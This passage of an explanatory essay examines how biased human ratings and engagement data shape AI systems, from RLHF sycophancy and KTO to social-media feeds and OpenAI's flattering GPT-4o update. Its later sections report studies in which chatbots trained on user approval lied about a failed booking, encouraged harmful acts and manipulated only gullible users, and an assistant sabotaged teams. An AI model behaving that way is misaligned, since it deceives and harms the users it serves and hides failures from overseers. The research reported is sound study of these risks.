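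The team then showed people a video of a simulated car either driving well or drifting and crashing, and asked them to compare 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. Those who had seen the crashes chose the more cautious clips slightly more often. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group), but neither group differed significantly from a third that had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. This is modest evidence, and it comes from driving rather than text, but Dandekar and colleagues' advice to show raters a representative sample of the system's current behaviour seems sensible for chatbots too.

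### Do trained models inherit the biases?

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a common habit of the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard method, in which developers reward high scores but penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case,

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(t × score)

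where t is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose raters prefer agreement with a false belief to an equally well-written correction 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives agreement a lead of log(55/45), or about 0.2. If the original model agrees 20% of the time and t is 10, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the model now agrees 65% of the time. If the original model had agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to 7%.

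Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy increases if agreeing answers are over-represented among high-scoring answers. They often found such gaps in score between agreeing and other answers, and the gaps changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they examined. Bias may also grow at an earlier stage, because *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports signs that reward models exaggerate modest biases in the ratings they learn from.

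Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic, an AI company, had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. It scored convincing agreement above a brief correction for 95% of the misconceptions. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored agreement above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. When the researchers used it to pick the best of 4,096 replies to these hardest cases, about 75% of the picks were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a scorer that always ranked truthful replies higher. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings were not its only cause.

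The preference for familiar text can make a model repetitive. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, training raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + α/w, where w is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. Suppose a model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is twice w, the power is 3 and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%.

*Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking the model for five jokes and their probabilities instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme lack of diversity. When researchers asked models to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of the replies gave the same one. The paper links this to training models to follow instructions, which involves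 more than human ratings.

The evidence that raters pass on the classic cognitive biases is weaker. In *Instructed to Bias* (2024), Itzhak and colleagues tested language models for three of these biases, including the certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue sure outcomes. The biases were stronger in models trained to follow instructions. But one of these models, Flan-T5, learned from examples of completed tasks rather than from raters' comparisons, so ratings cannot be the whole explanation. In a 2025 follow-up, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky swapped the instruction data between models and found that the biases depended mainly on the models' earlier training on large collections of text.

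Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people on moral dilemmas and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could change their advice. The researchers traced both tendencies to chatbot training by comparing models before and after it. People did not share the tendency to say "no", so the models cannot simply have copied it from human choices. Raters might have rewarded cautious-sounding answers, but the researchers did not test this.

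### Giving suspect comparisons a lower β

Horter and colleagues use a language model as a judge, so that the reward model learns less from ratings that look biased. If the judge puts the probability of bias at D, the comparison gets the rationality parameter

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. An estimate of 0.3 therefore gives a β of 0.95, while an estimate of 0.5 gives 0.05.

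The main experiment used about 29,000 questions designed to reveal 29 cognitive biases. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and the researchers simulated the raters' choices. The table shows how often a model gave the correct answer after training on different mixtures of biased and correct ratings.

| Biased ratings per correct rating | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
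| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The same model was correct 42.4% of the time before this training, so training with the judge's estimates improved it on every mixture. When there were three biased ratings for every correct one, using a random β for each comparison did about as badly as using a fixed β. The corrected model scored half a percentage point lower than the original on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, but the difference was not significant.

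A short calculation shows why no fixed β could work. If the chosen answer leads the other by g points, the slope of the usual training penalty, −log P(chosen over rejected), as g increases is

−β / (1 + exp(βg))

When the two answers have equal scores, g is 0 and the slope is −β/2, so each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up in proportion to that comparison's β. Suppose one rater chooses the correct answer and three choose the biased one. The correct answer comes out ahead only if the β of the correct rating is more than three times the β of each biased rating. If β is fixed at the same value for every rating, the biased answer comes out ahead, whether that value is high or low. If β is 0.95 for the correct rating and 0.05 for each biased one, the correct answer comes out well ahead.

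The slope is negative for every positive β, so a comparison always favours the answer the rater chose. Lowering β towards 0 can weaken the comparison's effect, but only a negative β would make it count as evidence for the other answer. Horter and colleagues' formula never produces a negative β. If all four raters chose the biased answer, the reward model would still learn to prefer it, only more slowly, unless it could generalise from better ratings of other questions. The method therefore needs some raters to resist the bias.

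The judge also has to take into account which answer the rater chose. In a smaller experiment with 205 questions, Horter and colleagues lowered β for every rating of a question that was likely to provoke a bias. This reduced the influence of correct and biased ratings equally, and the trained model was correct 9.4% of the time, about the same as with β fixed at 1. Using the judge's estimate for the chosen answer instead raised accuracy to 54.6%, although the test set had only 21 questions. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan proposed in 2024 to adjust β using signs of difficulty, such as how long the rater took. The smaller experiment suggests that such signs would not be enough when most raters make the same mistake.

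### What the judge contributes

In the main experiment, the judge identified the more biased answer 82% of the time. For the 21 biases that it recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with β fixed at 1. The share hardly rose for the four biases that it could barely recognise. The judge also had help from the researchers, who used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases whose direction it tended to get wrong, and reversed its estimates for them.

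A judge that can usually tell which of two answers is biased could often have chosen the correct answer itself. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but this comparison does not show how much the raters' choices added to the judge's own. Training a reward model on the judge's choices alone would be a useful further test.

The judge also supplies the normative assumption that behaviour cannot provide. In the main experiment, the "correct" answer was the option that the dataset's measure scored as least biased. That is reasonable for the Linda problem, where one answer breaks a law of probability. But people rating chatbot responses often face questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a warning is helpful or patronising. If the judge treated a preference for warnings as a bias, it would give less weight to raters who sincerely want them.

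Horter and colleagues recognise the danger of paternalism and say they reinterpret ratings only in situations where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is strongest for errors of fact or logic, and weaker for choices people stand by after seeing the rule they have broken, as many did in the Bonn experiment on gambles.

Language models are also biased judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests them on pairs of answers altered to bring out particular biases, including a preference for specific details and complex terminology. If human raters and the model judging their ratings both favor technical language, the model may not detect the raters' bias.

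Whether a developer may discount ratings depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes between treating them as an extension of someone else's judgement, as evidence, and as an exercise of authority. If ratings are evidence, it makes sense to discount unreliable ones. But if raters are supposed to have a say in how a chatbot behaves, a developer needs a better reason to discount some of their ratings than that a language model flagged them as suspect.

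### Subtracting a bias

A correction can reverse a comparison if it subtracts the effect of the bias instead of lowering β. Suppose raters prefer an assertive answer to a cautious one 60% of the time, which gives log odds of about 0.4. If the assertive tone alone adds 1 to the log odds, the remaining difference is −0.6, so the cautious answer is better. The effect of tone is hard to estimate, because Xing's theorem on default tendencies implies that more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal it. Researchers could estimate it by changing an answer's tone while keeping its content the same. The hidden instructions that Hosking and colleagues used changed both, since the assertive answers contained more errors.

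Shapira and colleagues propose a similar correction for sycophancy, which subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with the user. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the raters' preference and keep the rate of agreement at 20%. They choose the penalty to stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result as little as possible. The correction does not remove sycophancy the original model already had. It also requires a way to recognise when the user is wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would discourage the model from confirming true beliefs.

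Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, adding an explicit request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the Claude 2 reward model was scoring. The answers it then picked were less sycophantic, so the reward model could partly distinguish truth from agreement but did not always give truth enough weight.

### Does KTO correct the bias or adopt it?

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds ideas from prospect theory into training. It needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, with no comparisons. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer is under the trained model than under the original one, and let z be a reference point based on how far the model has moved overall. KTO gives an answer the value

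λ_good / (1 + exp(−a(r − z))) if the rater approved of it

λ_bad / (1 + exp(−a(z − r))) if the rater disapproved

and trains the model to make the total as large as possible. The constant a sets how quickly the value levels off. Each formula produces an S-shaped curve around the reference point, much like the value function in prospect theory, and setting λ_bad higher than λ_good would represent loss aversion.

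To correct for loss aversion, one would include it in the planner (the model of how a rater's values lead to their choices), infer the rater's values with that bias removed, and then maximise those values. KTO instead puts the prospect-theory curve in the objective and maximises the result, so it keeps the assumed loss aversion instead of correcting for it.

When raters disagree about an answer, KTO makes it more probable if p × λ_good is greater than (1 − p) × λ_bad, where p is the share of raters who approve. With equal weights, more than half the raters must approve. With the textbook loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25, more than 69% must. The higher threshold makes the model more cautious about disputed answers, but it does not distinguish a wrong answer that sounds confident from a correct one that some people dislike. If 80% of raters approve of the wrong answer, KTO makes it more probable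 with either weighting.

Developers often use the two weights to compensate for having more labels of one kind than the other. KTO transforms a change in the model's probabilities, not an amount of money, so it does not directly teach a chatbot to be loss averse about gambles. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or outperformed methods based on comparisons for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO is therefore a practical way to use simple approvals, but this result does not show that it removes raters' biases.

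### Hidden context

A single score for each answer can also hide that raters used different standards. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's values, the instructions they received, or a bias that affected them at the time.

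Suppose 60% of raters judge by tone and rank three answers A, B, C, while 40% check the facts and rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, averaging 70%. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary reward learning ranks answers by this average, known as the Borda count, so B scores highest even though most raters prefer A. Here the result happens to favour the raters who checked the facts. If C were replaced by an answer that everyone ranked last, A would score highest, with an average of 80% to B's 70%.

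Their method estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In the first example, A would have a wide range because some raters put it first and others put it last. A developer could then investigate the disagreement or avoid answers that might score very badly. The team tried the second option on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. It made the reward model less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

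A wide range shows that people disagree but not which of them are mistaken. The range also cannot reveal a bias that all the raters share. For example, if they all trust the assertive answer, it will have a high score and a narrow range.

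## Systems that learn from clicks and approval

Data on what people like comes from ordinary users as well as paid raters. Social media companies rank posts by predicting what each user will click on, watch or reply to, and chatbot companies record when users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. This data is cheap and plentiful, but it often comes from people who are distracted or tempted, and the systems trained on it help decide what the same people see next.

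### An impulsive and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten most of a bowl of potato chips. A host who concluded that the guest loved chips would refill the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would move it. The paper models a company in the host's position that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

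In the model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. A post is worth v̄ on average to the reflective self while its interest lasts, and viewing any post takes time worth W. After each post, the reflective self is still interested with probability q. Once its interest has run out, it would like to leave, but with probability p the latest post appeals to the impulsive self and the user carries on to the next one anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. On average, the user views 1/(1 − q) posts while interested and p/(1 − p) afterwards, so

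posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows these averages and doesn't open the app if the benefit would be negative.

Suppose v̄ is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The user then wants to see five posts on average, each with a net benefit of 2.

| Moreishness p | Extra posts | Total viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
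| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | none, because the user stays away | 0 | 0 |

A company that experimented with its feed to increase viewing would move down this table, and each change up to p = 0.9 would look like an improvement. Viewing peaks at p = 10/11, where the benefit is 0. If the content becomes any more moreish, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some of the heaviest users of a platform suddenly delete their accounts.

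The company cannot tell from the length of a visit whether the user is benefiting. With p = 0.8, the user views nine posts for a benefit of 6. With posts that have no moreishness but hold the user's interest for longer (p = 0 and q = 8/9), the user also views nine posts, but the benefit is 18.

### When longer visits are better

Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. If v̄ rises with moreishness as v̄ = 3 + p, the benefit peaks at 11.5, when p ≈ 0.55. Viewing peaks at p ≈ 0.94, where the benefit is again 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximises viewing is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish or holds interest for longer while offering less per post. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it has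 about the same value, maximising viewing is nearly the best thing a company can do for its users.

A company could find out which situation it is in by asking people how long they want to spend on the site. In the third row of the table, users would say they want to view five posts but would view nine. The difference of four equals p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8.

The model also predicts when reminders to take a break will help. Suppose a company with p = 0.9 replaces one post in ten with a reminder that has no value, no moreishness and no effect on the reflective self's interest. The averages become p = 0.81, v̄ = 2.7 and q = 0.82. Viewing falls from 14 items to about 10, and the benefit rises from 1 to about 5. If the posts had no moreishness, the same reminders would lower the benefit from 10 to 9.4.

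These calculations count only benefits to the reflective self, a normative assumption that someone who enjoys aimless scrolling might reject. They also assume that users can predict how much they will benefit from a visit, which would be hard on a feed that keeps changing.

### From behaviour back to wants

*The Inversion Problem* (2023), by the three researchers and the economist Jens Ludwig, argues more broadly that designers often predict what people do when they need to know what people think or want. Its hypothetical example is a smart pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner has been buying only small bags of Doritos to limit how many they eat. Because the Doritos always run out, the pantry orders larger and larger bags. It predicts accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to.

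The paper compares behaviour to sonar echoes. A submarine commander cannot work out distance from an echo's return time without knowing the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Collecting more echoes cannot replace this knowledge of physics. For a system that learns values, the planner plays the same role as the physics.

*The Inversion Problem* draws its main real example from a 2022 audit of Facebook by Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan. Facebook's Feed algorithm ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower in India, even after the researchers allowed for users' interest in the content. Yet users valued both groups of friends about equally when the researchers asked which posts they wanted to see. People choose new friends more slowly, and the algorithm that suggests them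 did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. People may hesitate to admit that they prefer posts by friends of their own race, but this would not explain the difference between the two algorithms.

The paper recommends comparing quick actions, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end. A large gap between the two suggests that people choose the content without thinking. Companies could also survey a small sample of users and apply what they learn to similar people and posts. However, even the slowest action in the data may be partly automatic. To estimate what people would choose with full deliberation, a designer needs a mathematical model of how the bias shrinks as people think for longer. But psychologists have mostly established only the direction of such effects.

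Partial corrections can still be worthwhile. People click on the top search results partly because of their position. Researchers measured this tendency with eye-tracking, and engineers then improved search rankings by allowing for it.

### What Twitter showed and what its users wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users through a crowdworking site. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

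The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings of the recent tweets varied.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents (+0.24) and left readers with a worse opinion of them. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than the most recent ones. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted, though the slight preference overall suggests that it was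 somewhat useful.

The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. In the Facebook audit, ranking by stated preferences had increased exposure to friends of another race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, in which case asking people what they want will not remove it.

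The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The pool of tweets for the third feed held only about twenty per person, half of which the algorithm had picked. The study also covered only one point in time, and the algorithm's earlier suggestions may have influenced which accounts people followed.

Later evidence supports this last concern. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 on the same platform, by then renamed X. Switching people from a chronological feed to the algorithm increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. After the researchers switched the algorithm off, users kept following accounts they had found through it, according to the University of St.Gallen. A chronological feed can therefore carry some of the algorithm's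 influence, so the Twitter audit may have underestimated it.

### Feeds that people choose

A feed can be less provocative without becoming less enjoyable. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky, over eight weeks around the 2024 American election. A feed that maximised predicted engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. It did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. A third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post extremely often. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results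 may not apply to other networks.

*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues for asking users directly and points out that clicks cannot reveal second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, such as a wish to be less drawn to celebrity gossip. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together their own news feeds. The feeds they built had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than random selections did. They contained about as much news from the other political side, so this study did not find the narrowing that the Twitter audit warned about.

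The way a company asks users what they want may matter as much as whether it asks. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and the standard feed 29% of the time. When people instead specified their wishes through a structured manual process, they preferred the resulting feed 33% of the time and the standard feed 28% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. People seem to have information that the algorithms lack, since *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that they predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do.

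### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that, among other changes, it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

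Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to go ahead, and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version.

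The trial could not be expected to catch this mistake, because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on their approval will flatter them, and users in a trial will approve of the flattery too. The testers' doubts were more useful because the testers judged the model by a different standard. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

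OpenAI changed several things at once and its explanation is an early assessment, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data. Paid raters can also make a model sycophantic by approving of answers that agree with the user. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when users in a trial liked the model.

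### Training on users' approval

Five months before the update, researchers had shown how approval could lead to worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a version of KTO to train small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, a user asked the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

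The models also learned which users to manipulate. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve of good advice, while two gullible users approve only of encouragement to do something harmful. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets 98 approvals. One that recognises the gullible users and gives only them the harmful encouragement gets all 100, so training favours this behaviour. In the experiments, the model learned to do this even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and it behaved well with almost everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from those of the original model.

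Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking test, the chatbot then stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

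The users were simulated, so what they approved of depended largely on the researchers' instructions. The results show what training can do if some people respond this way, but not how many people do. More recently, Google DeepMind (2026) studied manipulation with 10,101 real participants in Britain, India and the United States. The study measured how often a model tried to manipulate people and how well it succeeded, by comparing their attitudes before and after a conversation. The model could manipulate when prompted to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour in the experiments. That makes the danger more credible, although the study did not test whether training on approval would produce such behaviour without prompting.

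### Using known biases against people

Correcting for a bias requires a system that knows about it, and the same knowledge can be used to exploit people. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000 and succeeds if the user watches to the end. Five numbers describe what each video offers to people's preferences, and five describe its use of tricks such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching preferences and five matching weaknesses. If A is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and B is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses, then

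probability of watching to the end = exp(−A² − B²)

benefit of watching = 10 − 100A²

A benefit of 0 means that the video is worth as much to the user as whatever else they would have done.

Suppose one video suits the user's preferences well but uses the wrong tricks, with A² = 0.07 and B² = 0.7. The user has a 46% chance of finishing it and gets a benefit of 3. Another video suits the user less well but uses the right tricks, with A² = 0.12 and B² = 0.14. The user has a 77% chance of finishing this one and gets a benefit of −2. A system that maximises completed videos will recommend the second.

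The simulation of 150 users gave similar averages. When a system had information about both the users' preferences and their weaknesses, and chose videos to maximise completions, users finished about 77% of them, with an average benefit of about −2.4. When a system with the same information chose the video closest to each user's preferences, users finished only about 46%, but the average benefit was about 3.

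Having information about people's values therefore did not remove the danger. The two systems had the same information and differed in benefit only because they were built to maximise different things. Among the systems that maximised completed videos, the one that started with information about only people's preferences did the least harm, but it got worse as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched. The one that started with information about only the weaknesses did the most harm at first and then improved. Over time, all of these systems approached the result of the one that had all the information from the start.

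The negative sign depends on the numbers that Gorman and Armstrong chose. If users had nothing better to do, so that the formula began with 15 instead of 10, even the exploitative system would leave them better off, with an average benefit of 2.6. The other system would average 8, so the gap between the two would stay the same.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system should learn values directly, rather than first learning people's biases and then inferring values from their behaviour. That would reduce the risk early on, when a system's goal is still wrong. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that nobody can infer values from behaviour without assumptions about biases, so a system that learns values directly would have to ask people, and their answers can be biased too. A system that maximises clicks could also discover people's weaknesses without anyone describing them.

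*Learning to Lie* (2025) supports this last point with a small experiment in which an AI assistant behaved normally towards teams of people for ten rounds and then tried to lower their scores for fifteen. With 13 teams, it chose its attacks using a machine-learning model that predicted people's behaviour from data, and it lowered their scores significantly. With 12 other teams, it used a cognitive model that the researchers had designed, and the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Keeping psychologists' knowledge of biases out of a system may therefore give people little protection if the system can learn from data how they will react.
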